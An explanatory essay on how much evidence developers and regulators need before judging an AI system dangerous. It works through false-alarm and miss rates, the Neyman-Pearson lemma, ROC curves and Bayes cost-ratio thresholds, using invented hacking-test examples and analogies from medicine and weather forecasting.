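# False alarms and missed dangers: setting evidence thresholds for judging AI systems dangerous

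## Two ways of misjudging whether an AI system is dangerous

Anyone who judges whether an AI system is too dangerous to train, release or keep running can make two mistakes. A false alarm is judging an acceptable system dangerous and wrongly halting it, and a missed danger is judging a dangerous system acceptable and letting it through. "Halting" here covers any decision to refuse, delay, restrict or withdraw a system. Statisticians and engineers have studied both errors for most of a century, and their results apply directly to how much evidence a developer or a government should want before giving either verdict. That amount depends on how often systems are dangerous, how well the tests tell dangerous systems from acceptable ones, and how much worse one mistake is than the other.

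Suppose a company has trained a language model and wants to sell access to it, but some of its staff fear that the model could guide a person with little skill through a serious cyberattack. Testers give the model a set of hacking tasks and score it from 0 to 100. The company has decided in advance to halt any model that scores at or above a cutoff of 60. The model is either dangerous or acceptable, and the company either halts it or releases it, so there are four possible outcomes.

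| | The model is dangerous | The model is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **The company halts it** | Correct halt: the attacks do not happen | False alarm: users lose a useful product, and the company loses time and income |
| **The company releases it** | Missed danger: attackers get the help | Correct release: users get the product, and no serious harm follows |

The company knows at once whether it has halted the model or gone ahead, but not whether the model is dangerous. If it halts a harmless model, it may never find out, because nobody will use the model and see that it does no harm. A missed danger is more likely to come to light, through the harm it causes. Before deciding, the company has only indirect tests of danger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from researchers at Google DeepMind, gives the example of evaluators who cannot watch an amateur build a bioweapon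 with a model's help, but can check whether the model helps that person pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. Some models that do well on such tests will be harmless in practice, and some that do badly will be dangerous.

Danger also comes in degrees. Musheno, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, counts a capability as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", and as significantly dangerous when more people can then do the harm, or can do it faster or on a larger scale. Someone therefore has to set a threshold. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives a worked example in which the threshold is code that spreads through a network and causes damage in 10% of attempts, so a model at 9% is classified differently from a model at 11%.

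### Rates, ratios and costs

Error rates describe what a rule does over many cases, so suppose the company tests 1,000 models and 100 of them are dangerous. The base rate, the probability that a model is dangerous before anyone knows its test result, is then 10%. Suppose also that 80 of the dangerous models score 60 or more and the other 20 score less. The miss rate, the share of dangerous models that the company judges acceptable, is then 20%. Of the 900 acceptable models, 90 also score 60 or more, so the false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable models that the company judges dangerous, is 10%.

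With a false-alarm rate of 10%, more than half of the rule's halts are still mistakes, because 90 of the 170 models it halts are acceptable. The rule releases the other 830 models, of which 20, or about 2.4%, are dangerous. That percentage is low even though the rule misses one dangerous model in five. Some researchers control this percentage instead of the miss rate. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026), which sets cutoffs for automated filters, does so under the name "false omission rate".

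The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability if the system is dangerous divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. A ratio above 1 is evidence of danger, a ratio below 1 is evidence of safety, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way. Eighty percent of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones score 60 or more, so a score in that range has a likelihood ratio of 8. The remaining 20% of dangerous models and 90% of acceptable ones score below 60, which gives a ratio of about 0.22.

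A high detection rate alone does not make a test informative. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows this with two invented red-team campaigns, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully. Both campaigns succeed against 90% of dangerous models. The first succeeds against only 10% of acceptable models, so its failure has a likelihood ratio of one ninth and is good evidence that the model is acceptable. The second succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, so its failure has a ratio of two thirds and is weak evidence. A developer that reports only how often its attackers succeed against dangerous models therefore omits a figure readers need, the success rate against acceptable models.

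The last quantity is the cost ratio, which is how many times worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. At that ratio, the 20 missed dangers above are as bad as 2,000 false alarms, so they far outweigh the 90 actual false alarms. At a ratio of 1, the false alarms do more of the total damage. Test results cannot determine this ratio because it is a judgement about harms and benefits, and people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about it.

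### Why one error falls as the other rises

The scores of dangerous and acceptable models overlap, so any cutoff will misclassify some models. The company can lower its cutoff to catch more of the dangerous ones, but it will then flag more of the acceptable ones too. The number of extra false alarms for each additional dangerous model caught depends on the shape of the overlap. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the figures above determine this tradeoff, and three possible cutoffs compare as follows. The harm from errors is measured in units of one false alarm.

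| Cutoff | Missed dangers (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Total cost at a cost ratio of 1 | Total cost at a cost ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower than 60 | 5 | 285 | 290 | 785 |
| 60 | 20 | 90 | 110 | 2,090 |
| Higher than 60 | 47 | 18 | 65 | 4,718 |

The test is the same in every row, and so are the models. Only the cutoff moves, and which cutoff is cheapest flips with the cost ratio. (Engineers draw all the pairs of detection rate and false-alarm rate that one test can reach as a ROC curve, and decision theorists turn the comparison of costs into an action threshold, the probability of danger above which halting has the lower expected cost.)

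One error rate, quoted without the other, is almost worthless as a recommendation, because a company that halts everything never misses a danger. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) makes the same point about a smaller decision, whether an automated system that drafts and checks an answer should release it. A rule that always abstains makes no false releases, but it also releases nothing. At a strict setting, the paper's own rule made no false releases on infeasible tasks and still released answers on 77% of feasible ones. At a looser setting, it released answers on 99% of feasible tasks and falsely released them on about 7% of infeasible ones.

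To reduce both errors at once, the company needs better evidence. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on a small language model solving mathematics problems, treating wrong solutions as the unsafe outputs. Some monitors used scores from a separate model trained to check each step of the reasoning, and others used only the first model's confidence in its own words. With the target false-alarm rate near 30%, the monitors with the separate checker caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, and those without it caught about half. Wrong mathematics is a mild danger, but the better evidence led to far fewer misses at the same target false-alarm rate.

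More data can substitute for a better signal, up to a point. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied how to certify that a model's failure rate is below a set tolerance when humans have time to grade only 100 answers and another language model grades 10,000 more. They held the chance of certifying an unreliable model at 5% and examined how often a reliable model was not certified. Adding the machine grades makes this second error less frequent only if the machine grader is accurate enough. With a poor grader, using the 100 human grades alone works better.

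### Training runs, releases and single requests

People make the dangerous-or-acceptable judgement at very different scales, and a cost ratio that suits one of them can be badly wrong for another.

A developer in the middle of a training run has to decide whether to continue. The finished system does not exist yet, so testers examine intermediate versions and extrapolate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that evaluations cannot run constantly in practice, so a model may become dangerous between two of them. This is one reason to test for skills somewhat below the dangerous level as well as at it, as *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* recommends. A false alarm at this point leaves computers idle and delays the work, but the developer can save the model and resume training later. A missed danger puts the developer's own systems at risk first, and outsiders too if someone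 steals the model or it gets out of its test environment.

Both errors do more harm when the decision is about a release. A wrongful halt deprives everyone who would have used the model, and a missed danger gives a dangerous model to everyone who can get access. The developer cannot recall the model if it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone can then copy). A developer that makes only a handful of releases a year also can't work out its error rates from its past decisions. The rates describe the rule that the developer follows, and somebody has to estimate them from tests on other models or from assumptions.

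Blocking a single request is the opposite case. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* treats letting a harmful input through as the critical failure and blocking a harmless one as a lower-priority loss of usefulness. A wrong block deprives one user of one answer, and even that can be avoided, since an alarm can instead send the case to a stronger checker or a human reviewer, as Schirmer and colleagues point out. But wrong blocks add up at high volume. Suppose a service gets a million requests a day and one in a thousand is harmful. A filter with a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 1% lets 50 harmful requests through and blocks 950, but it also blocks 9,990 harmless ones. The operator can count errors daily and adjust the cutoff, which nobody can do with a release.

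The decisions also depend on one another. A model that would be too dangerous to release without a filter may be acceptable with a good one, and the decision to release it then depends partly on evidence of the filter's miss rate.

### Where the theory comes from, and why its labels mislead

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, gave the two errors their modern treatment. They thought they could not know whether each separate hypothesis is true, so they looked for rules of behaviour that would not be wrong too often in the long run. Their best-known result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies the rule with the fewest errors of one kind for a given rate of the other. They gave the example of a court that may convict an innocent man or acquit a guilty one. Mathematics could show how to control the two risks, they wrote, but the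 choice of balance between them "must be left to the investigator". In the 1940s Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, dropped the assumption that the amount of evidence is fixed in advance. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, described a plan for collecting cases until the total is strong enough to decide. The investigator can choose both risks of error. In the same period Wald built a general decision theory in which every wrong choice carries a loss. A third approach came from work on radar. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, asked how an observer should decide whether a varying voltage is pure noise or a signal mixed with noise. They belonged to a defence electronics group at the University of Michigan. According to Acoustics Today (2021), colleagues there applied the theory,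 with its vocabulary of hits, misses and false alarms, to human hearing.

The textbook terms "type I error" and "type II error" cause confusion in AI safety. A type I error is rejecting the default hypothesis when it is true, and a type II error is failing to reject it when it is false, so the meaning of each term depends on which hypothesis the analyst chose as the default. Feng and colleagues start from the hypothesis that the model fails too often, so their type I error is certifying an unsafe model and their type II error is withholding a safe one. Schirmer and colleagues start from the hypothesis that the output is safe, so their type I error is a false alarm and their type II error is a missed danger. Kaur likewise takes acceptable risk as the default. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, put the burden of proof on the claim that a capability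 is absent, which matches Feng and colleagues' approach. A promise to keep type I errors below 5% could therefore mean that fewer than one in twenty unsafe models gets a certificate, or that fewer than one in twenty safe outputs sets off an alarm.

The terms "false alarm" and "missed danger" keep their meanings whether the null hypothesis is that a system is safe or that it is dangerous. So does "false-safe rate", the term that *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses for the rate at which its automated graders pass a response that breaks the rules.

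The choice of default matters because it determines the outcome when there is little evidence. If an analyst runs no tests, a model presumed unsafe stays uncertified, while a model presumed safe is certified.

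## Limiting one error rate: the Neyman–Pearson rule

Under the Neyman–Pearson rule, an evaluator sets the highest rate they will tolerate for one of the two errors, false alarms or missed dangers. They then choose the way of turning test results into verdicts that has the lowest rate of the other error while staying within this limit. Much of the rule's appeal is that it needs no base rate or cost ratio, since people rarely agree on either. It does require knowing how often acceptable and dangerous systems produce each result.

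Suppose a developer gives a model 20 separate hacking tasks. An acceptable model solves each task with probability 0.1, and a dangerous one with probability 0.4. Acceptable models then solve 2 tasks on average and dangerous ones 8, but individual scores vary by chance. If p is the chance of solving one task, the chance of solving exactly k of them is C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k), where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of 20. If the developer judges a model dangerous when it solves 5 or more tasks, the false-alarm rate is the sum of these chances for 5 or more solved tasks at p = 0.1, and the miss rate is the sum for 4 or fewer at p = 0.4.

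| Cutoff (solved tasks) | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.2% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| 6 | 1.1% | 12.6% | 87.4% |
| 5 | 4.3% | 5.1% | 94.9% |
| 4 | 13.3% | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| 3 | 32.3% | 0.4% | 99.6% |

A developer that limits false alarms to 5% should use a cutoff of 5. A cutoff of 4 breaks the limit, and a cutoff of 6 misses more dangerous models than it has to. (In theory the developer could use up the spare 0.7 points by lottery, halting about 8% of the models that solve exactly four tasks. The miss rate would fall to 4.8%, but it's hard to imagine anyone defending such a halt.)

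### Why the likelihood ratio gives the best rule

A cutoff on the number of solved tasks is only one possible rule for this test. The developer could instead halt systems that solve the last three tasks, or systems that solve an even number. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, for a given false-alarm rate, no rule misses fewer dangerous systems than one that halts a system whenever the likelihood ratio of its result exceeds a fixed value.

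In the example, each solved task multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.4/0.1, or 4, and each failed task multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. Solving a task instead of failing it therefore makes the ratio six times as large. The ratio is about 0.39 for a model that solves four tasks, 2.3 for five and 14 for six. Because the ratio rises with every solved task, a cutoff on the count is also a cutoff on the likelihood ratio, so no other rule with the same false-alarm rate has a lower miss rate.

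The proof is easiest to see if the limit on false alarms is treated as a total to divide among the possible test results. Halting models that solve exactly six tasks adds 0.9 percentage points to the false-alarm rate and 12.4 to the detection rate. For exactly five tasks the figures are 3.2 and 7.5, and for exactly four they are 9.0 and 3.5. The detection gained per point of false-alarm rate is the likelihood ratio, so the developer should start with the results that have the highest ratios and add others until the false-alarm rate reaches its limit.

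Neyman and Pearson made this exact by comparing the likelihood-ratio rule with any rival that has the same false-alarm rate. Results on which both rules would halt don't affect the comparison. Because the false-alarm rates are equal, acceptable systems produce results on which only the likelihood-ratio rule halts exactly as often as results on which only the rival halts. Every result in the first group has a likelihood ratio at or above the fixed value, and every result in the second has a ratio at or below it. Dangerous systems therefore produce results in the first group at least as often as results in the second, so the rival catches no more of them than the likelihood-ratio rule does.

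Choosing the wrong summary of the data makes a test miss more often, even with the same limit on false alarms. In one of Neyman and Pearson's examples, a statistician has five measurements from a population with a known average and wants to know whether its spread is the usual one or twice as large. With a 1% limit on wrongly rejecting the usual spread, a test based on the ordinary sample variance misses the doubled spread 49% of the time, compared with 42% for the likelihood-ratio test, which also uses the known average.

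Counting solved tasks works here because each of the 20 tasks provides equally strong evidence. If acceptable models solved one of them only 1% of the time and dangerous models still solved it 40% of the time, solving it would multiply the likelihood ratio by 40 instead of 4, but would still add only one to the count. The tasks also have to be independent. If they all depend on one skill, a model that solves one will tend to solve the others, so the 20 tasks provide less evidence than the formula assumes.

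The lemma also compares two exact solving rates, 0.1 and 0.4, while real dangerous models will vary. Neyman and Pearson found that in some problems a single family of rules is best against every alternative. This is one of those problems, because solving more tasks is stronger evidence for any solving rate above 0.1. The best rule is therefore still a cutoff, but its miss rate depends heavily on how capable the dangerous model is. With a cutoff of 5, the developer misses 24% of dangerous models that solve 30% of tasks, and 63% of those that solve 20%. A miss rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also states the solving rate it assumed for a dangerous model.

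Evaluators must estimate the solving rates too, and mistakes in those estimates can push the error rate above its limit. Feng and colleagues had to estimate their machine grader's error rates, so they made the certification cutoff stricter to allow for the uncertainty. This kept the rate of certifying unreliable models within the limit, but the test certified fewer reliable models than an ideal version that used the grader's exact error rates.

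### The ROC curve

Each row of the table is a point on the test's ROC curve, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. The digits in this sketch are the cutoffs.

```
Detection rate
100% |                                3
     |             4
 95% |    5
     |
 90% |
     | 6
 85% |
     |
 80% |
     |
 75% |7
     +------------------------------------
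      0         10        20        30
              False-alarm rate (%)
```

The full curve starts at the bottom left, where the developer halts nothing, and ends at the top right, where it halts everything. It climbs steeply at first, bends around a cutoff of 5 and then runs almost flat. Moving the cutoff from 5 to 4 raises the detection rate by 3.5 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 9.0, so the slope there is 0.39, which is the likelihood ratio of a score of 4. The best rule halts on the results with the highest likelihood ratios first, so its curve never gets steeper. An uninformative test would follow the diagonal, where the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate.

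On this plot, a 5% limit on false alarms is a vertical line, and the developer chooses the highest point on the curve that is on or to the left of that line. A limit on misses is a horizontal line, and the developer chooses the leftmost point on the curve that is on or above it. Only a better test moves the curve, and engineers measure the improvement as discriminability.

### Which error to limit

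A developer that limits false alarms to 1% has to use a cutoff of 7, which lets through a quarter of the dangerous models. Limiting misses to 1% instead requires a cutoff of 3, which halts nearly a third of the acceptable models.

In 1933 Neyman and Pearson thought that the choice facing the court in their example would depend on whether the punishment was death or a fine, on the danger from released criminals and on the ethical views of the day. Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, gave the firmer advice to limit the error that matters more and then minimise the other. His example was a test on mice of whether a food additive causes cancer. The manufacturer may be more anxious to avoid wrongly finding the additive carcinogenic, while the person who will eat it is more anxious to avoid wrongly finding it harmless, so they would limit opposite errors in the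 same test. An AI developer and the people its model might harm could disagree in the same way, although a developer also has a lot to lose from a missed danger.

Experiments on whether AI helps people do harm often follow the convention in behavioural science of assuming by default that the AI makes no difference and using a 5% significance level to limit false alarms. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that such studies should "invert the usual priorities of behavioral science", because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They want each study to be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be worrying, such as a fivefold improvement in what a person can do. They also want gentler corrections when a study tests many outcomes, since strict ones can hide real risks.

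Vaccaro and colleagues keep the 5% significance level, so their standard allows a 5% rate for both false alarms and misses. On Neyman's advice, a study would instead limit misses first and let false alarms rise as far as necessary. Their standard is still far better than a small study with the usual limit on false alarms. Neyman warned that an experimenter who insists on a 1% limit with too few observations may have only a 2% chance of detecting a large effect, and he called such an experiment "not worth performing". The hacking test has a similar problem if the developer cuts it to 5 tasks. A 1% limit on false alarms then requires a cutoff of 3, which misses 68% of dangerous models. With 40 tasks and a cutoff of 9, the false-alarm rate is about 1.5% and the miss rate is 0.6%.

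*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) shows why this matters when a study finds no effect. In this randomised trial, novices attempted biology tasks in a physical laboratory, with or without access to language models. Access did not improve completion of the main sequence of tasks, which imitated a workflow for reconstructing a virus or other organism from its genes.

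However, few people in either group finished that sequence, and the paper acknowledges that this makes the result less informative. A 5% limit on false alarms does not limit misses, so a non-significant result like this one is weak evidence that the models are harmless. For such cases, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers may claim safety only if the data show that the effect lies within bounds they set beforehand.

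### The cost ratio implied by a fixed limit

A developer that adopts a 5% limit without discussing costs has still taken a position on them. Suppose again that it tests 1,000 models and 100 are dangerous. With a cutoff of 5, it makes about 39 false alarms and misses about 5 dangerous models. Lowering the cutoff to 4 would catch 3.5 more dangerous models, on average, at the price of 81 more false alarms, or 23 for each one caught. Raising it to 6 would avoid 29 false alarms but miss 7.5 more dangerous models, so it would save about 4 false alarms for each extra miss. A cutoff of 5 is therefore the cheapest choice only if a missed danger costs between about 4 and 23 times as much as a false alarm. (Bayes' theorem gives the same range directly.)

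If the developer limits misses to 5% instead, it has to lower the cutoff to 4, because a cutoff of 5 misses 5.1%. A cutoff of 4 implies a cost ratio between 23 and 139. Kaur's regulator has a cost ratio of 100, so it should accept that cutoff and its false-alarm rate of 13.3%.

The implied ratio also depends on the base rate, which isn't used to set the limit. If only 1% of models are dangerous, a cutoff of 5 is the best choice when a missed danger is between 42 and 254 times as bad as a false alarm. If half are dangerous, the range is 0.4 to 2.6 times. A developer that applies one 5% limit to both groups is in effect treating a missed danger as much less serious in the group where dangerous models are common, and I can see no good reason to do that.

 

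### Fisher's objection

Ronald Fisher, who had popularised significance tests in the 1920s, thought this approach misunderstood science. Error Statistics' *R.A. Fisher* (2018) reprints the summary of his 1955 attack, in which he denied that significance tests are "some kind of acceptance procedure" leading to decisions. Acceptance procedures come from industry, and Birnbaum (1977), in *The Neyman-Pearson Theory*, gives the standard case of a lamp manufacturer that tests a sample from a batch to decide whether to put the batch on the market. Fisher thought a scientist weighing a hypothesis was doing something different from this. He also argued that nobody can calculate the rate of the second error from the default hypothesis alone, and that failing to reject the default does not establish it.

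Neyman (1956), in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, agreed that the default alone is not enough, and replied that a testing problem only makes sense once the experimenter has specified the alternatives. In the hacking test, the miss rate can be calculated only because someone has specified that dangerous models solve 40% of tasks. Neyman added that Fisher had himself treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect. In early field trials with very few repetitions, Fisher found no significant interaction between two fertilisers and presented the results as if there were none. He could have used the miss rate to judge whether that was safe. Lehmann (1993), in *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses*, judged the two theories complementary in their main practical aspects.

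A company with a finished model is in much the same position as the lamp manufacturer. It has to release the model or hold it back, and waiting for more evidence has the same consequences as holding it back. Fisher's objection has little force against using an error limit to make that decision, but more against reporting only the verdict. A model that solves 5 tasks and one that solves 12 both fail at a cutoff of 5, but their likelihood ratios are 2.3 and about 650,000. Anyone who weighs false alarms against missed dangers differently needs the score to reach their own verdict.

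Fisher also objected to justifying a test by imagining endless repetitions of it, and the objection seems fair when a developer releases only a few models a year. Neyman replied in 1977 that the repetitions need not be alike. Over a long and varied series of decisions, the share of errors will be close to the average of the limits that people chose. That offers some reassurance to a regulator who oversees many releases, but it concerns only how often errors happen, and one missed danger may do more harm than all the others together. Neyman and Pearson had noted this difficulty in a 1933 footnote. If people will use the samples that pass and discard the rest, they wrote, other ideas of relative value may come in, and the problem is "no longer the simple one of discriminating between hypotheses".

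## Combining base rates, evidence and costs: the Bayes threshold

An evaluator who is willing to state a base rate and a cost ratio does not need to pick an error limit. Those two numbers and the test result settle which verdict has the lower expected cost, and the calculation takes a few lines. Count the cost of a false alarm as 1 and the cost of a missed danger as R, so that R is the cost ratio. Let p be the probability that the system is dangerous, given everything the evaluator knows. Halting is a mistake only if the system is acceptable, so its expected cost is 1 − p. Releasing is a mistake only if the system is dangerous, so its expected cost is p × R. Halting is cheaper when p × R is larger than 1 − p, which rearranges to

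p > 1/(1 + R).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. It is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, about 9% at a cost ratio of 10, 1% at 100 and 0.1% at 1,000. A regulator with a ratio of 100 should therefore halt a model that has only a 2% chance of being dangerous. Among 50 such models, on average 49 are acceptable and one is dangerous, and wrongly halting the 49 does about half as much harm as missing the dangerous one.

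The same rule is often easier to use with odds. A base rate of 10% means odds of 9 to 1 that a system is acceptable. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of danger after a test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result. Halting is cheaper when the odds of danger after the test exceed 1/R, so the evaluator should halt when

likelihood ratio > (odds of acceptable to dangerous before the test) / R.

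Kaur derives this rule in terms of how strong the evidence must be before a regulator releases a model. With a cost ratio of 100, a regulator that starts from even odds of danger needs evidence that cuts those odds a hundredfold, while one that starts from a base rate of 10% needs only an elevenfold cut.

Each cost in the ratio is measured against the right decision. The cost of a missed danger is the cost of releasing a dangerous system minus the cost of halting it, and the cost of a false alarm is the cost of halting an acceptable system minus the cost of releasing it. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, writes the rule this way because halting can itself do harm. His example is the phase-out of refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. Some substitutes proved toxic to laboratory animals, and some cost many times more, which slowed the spread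 of refrigeration in poorer countries. These harms would have occurred whether or not the old refrigerants were harmful.

This correction can be large. Suppose a missed danger costs 100 and a false alarm costs 1. Now suppose halting the model also pushes its users to a less well-tested rival, which adds a cost of 1 whether or not the model is dangerous. A false alarm then costs 2, and a missed danger costs only 99 more than a correct halt. The cost ratio falls from 100 to just under 50, and the action threshold doubles.

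### How the cutoff moves

This table shows the total cost of errors when the 20-task hacking test is used on 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous. One false alarm has a cost of 1.

| Cost ratio | Release all | Halt at 6 or more | Halt at 5 or more | Halt at 4 or more | Halt at 2 or more | Halt all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 23 | 44 | 121 | 547 | 900 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 136 | 90 | 136 | 548 | 900 |
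| 100 | 10,000 | 1,266 | 548 | 279 | 553 | 900 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 12,570 | 5,134 | 1,716 | 600 | 900 |

At a cost ratio of 1, the best cutoff is 6 solved tasks, and at 100 it is 4. A cutoff of 3 is best for ratios between about 140 and 830. At 1,000 the best cutoff is 2, and the company then halts 61% of acceptable models to miss only about one dangerous model in 2,000. The likelihood ratios give the same cutoff without a table. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the company should halt on any result with a likelihood ratio above 9/1,000, or 0.009. Two solved tasks have a likelihood ratio of 0.011 and one has 0.002, so the cutoff is 2.

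Few companies would tolerate a test that halts most of their acceptable models, but the bottom row shows that the more comfortable cutoffs lead to large losses if the ratio really is 1,000. Even a cutoff of 4 leads to nearly twice the loss of halting every model.

The base rate matters as much as the cost ratio, because the rule depends only on their combination. If 1% of models are dangerous instead of 10%, the odds that a model is acceptable are 99 to 1. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the company should then halt on any likelihood ratio above 0.099, and the best cutoff goes back up to 4.

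The 1% case also shows how the cost ratio can reverse the default decision. At a ratio of 1,000, the action threshold is about 0.1%. An untested model has a 1% chance of being dangerous, so the company should halt it unless evidence cuts the odds of danger about tenfold. A result of three or fewer solved tasks is enough, and 87% of acceptable models score that low. At a ratio of 10, the action threshold is 9%, and the company should release the same untested model unless evidence raises the odds of danger about tenfold. The base rate and the cost ratio therefore determine who bears the burden of proof, so nobody has to choose it as a separate principle. The burden shifts at a cost ratio of 99 when the base rate is 1%, and at a ratio of 9 when the base rate is 10%.

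Kaivanto uses the extreme cases to explain two slogans. Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, regulators should not put off cost-effective protection just because the science is uncertain. In his model this is correct when missed dangers are so much worse than false alarms that the best cutoff lies below almost any score the test could produce, so waiting for the result is pointless. The weak form of the "innovation principle", which industry groups have promoted, fits the opposite case, in which false alarms are so much worse that regulators should let the product through. With the 20-task test and a 10% base rate, the precautionary case begins at a cost ratio of about 30,000, above which the company should halt even a model that fails every task. With a weaker test, it begins at a much lower ratio. If people think the tests are worthless, they will decide by the costs and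 base rate alone, so Kaivanto expects groups with different views of the costs to polarise.

### Treatment thresholds and frost warnings

Doctors and weather forecasters have used versions of this rule for decades. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the original medical formula, which is to treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). B is how much better off a sick patient is with the treatment than without it, and H is how much worse off a healthy patient is with it. B/H is thus a cost ratio, and it too compares each error with the right decision.

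Pauker and Kassirer (1980) extended their formula in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* to include the option of testing first. They derived two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the lower one and treat without testing above the upper one. The test is worth doing only between them, where its result could change the decision.

The hacking test also has two such thresholds. If the company cuts it to five tasks and has a cost ratio of 1,000, even a model that fails all five stays above the action threshold whenever the base rate is higher than about 0.75%. At a base rate of 1%, the company would have to halt every model regardless of its score, so the test would be useless. It would also be useless below a base rate of about one in a million, because even a model that solves all five tasks would stay below the action threshold.

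Doctors have not widely adopted the formula. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that its thresholds have usually seemed implausibly far from the probabilities at which doctors act, and they offer two explanations. The first is that patients weigh harms differently. Suppose a disease leads to a serious event in 20% of the people who have it, and a drug halves that risk but causes equally serious bleeding in 2% of those who take it. The threshold for treatment is a 20% probability of disease. It rises to 40% for a patient who dreads bleeding twice as much as the event.

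Their second explanation is double counting, a mistake AI evaluators can easily make too. Doctors sometimes diagnose a disease by the event that treatment is supposed to prevent, such as a new blood clot. The probability of disease then already includes the probability of harm, so counting harm again when calculating the benefit of treatment gives the wrong threshold.

Suppose that a catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and that a model with a given capability has a 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe. If "dangerous" means having the capability, the cost ratio is 100 (1% of 10,000). If it means that the model would lead to a catastrophe, the cost ratio is 10,000 and the base rate is a hundred times lower. Either definition works as long as the base rate and the cost ratio both use it. Combining the lower base rate with the lower cost ratio understates the case for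 halting a hundredfold, and combining the two higher figures overstates it by as much.

Weather forecasters call their version of this rule the cost-loss model. In Richardson's *Predictability and economic value*, a person can pay C for protection against bad weather, and loses L if it comes and they are unprotected. Protection is worth buying when the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L. The earlier rule gives the same threshold, because a false alarm costs C and a missed storm costs L − C more than protection would have, which makes the cost ratio (L − C)/C. Studies that Richardson cites put C/L at 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. An orchard owner should therefore take precautions when the chance of damaging weather is only a few per cent, even though the precautions will usually be unnecessary.

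In December 2008, forecasters in central Pennsylvania predicted three to five inches of overnight snow. Grumm, in *Using Ensemble Prediction Systems for Decision Support Activities*, describes an institution there that could keep its roads and car parks clear for $3,000 to $4,000 in overtime, or risk a closure costing more than $1 million. About an inch fell, and the forecaster felt that he had failed. Grumm disagrees, because he puts the chance of more than three inches at roughly 40%, provided that everything fell as snow, and with these costs the overtime was worth paying for at any chance above about 0.4%. A developer that halts a model later found to be harmless may also have made a good decision, depending on the probability of danger at the time.

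Weather forecasters have a daily record of whether they were right, which AI evaluators lack. If it rains on only half of the days to which forecasters gave a 70% chance of rain, they can correct their probabilities.

### What anyone knows about the base rate

Nobody has a count of dangerous and acceptable frontier models to calculate a base rate from. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that AI has so far killed too few people to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe current systems, while people are worried about future ones. Kaur calls the base rates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms contested and largely unmeasured. That leaves expert opinion, which varies enormously.

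Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no new precautions, and 12% if they took pragmatic ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if rapidly.

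Part of the gap between the two probabilities comes from the definitions. Saeri and colleagues count a million deaths or $100 billion of damage as a catastrophe, while the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the death of more than a tenth of humanity. A 21.5% chance of a million deaths is 215,000 expected deaths, and a 0.08% chance of 800 million is 640,000. This calculation is crude, partly because an event could meet the first definition without killing anyone. But it shows that the first probability is about 270 times the second, while the second figure for expected deaths is about three times the first. An evaluator who combines the probability from one survey with the cost implied by the other's definition will miss how the larger harm offsets the lower probability.

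Other differences are harder to explain away. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5%, and a mean of 16.2%, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among people attending a public event at Harvard. They had chosen to attend, and the question was worded slightly differently for them.

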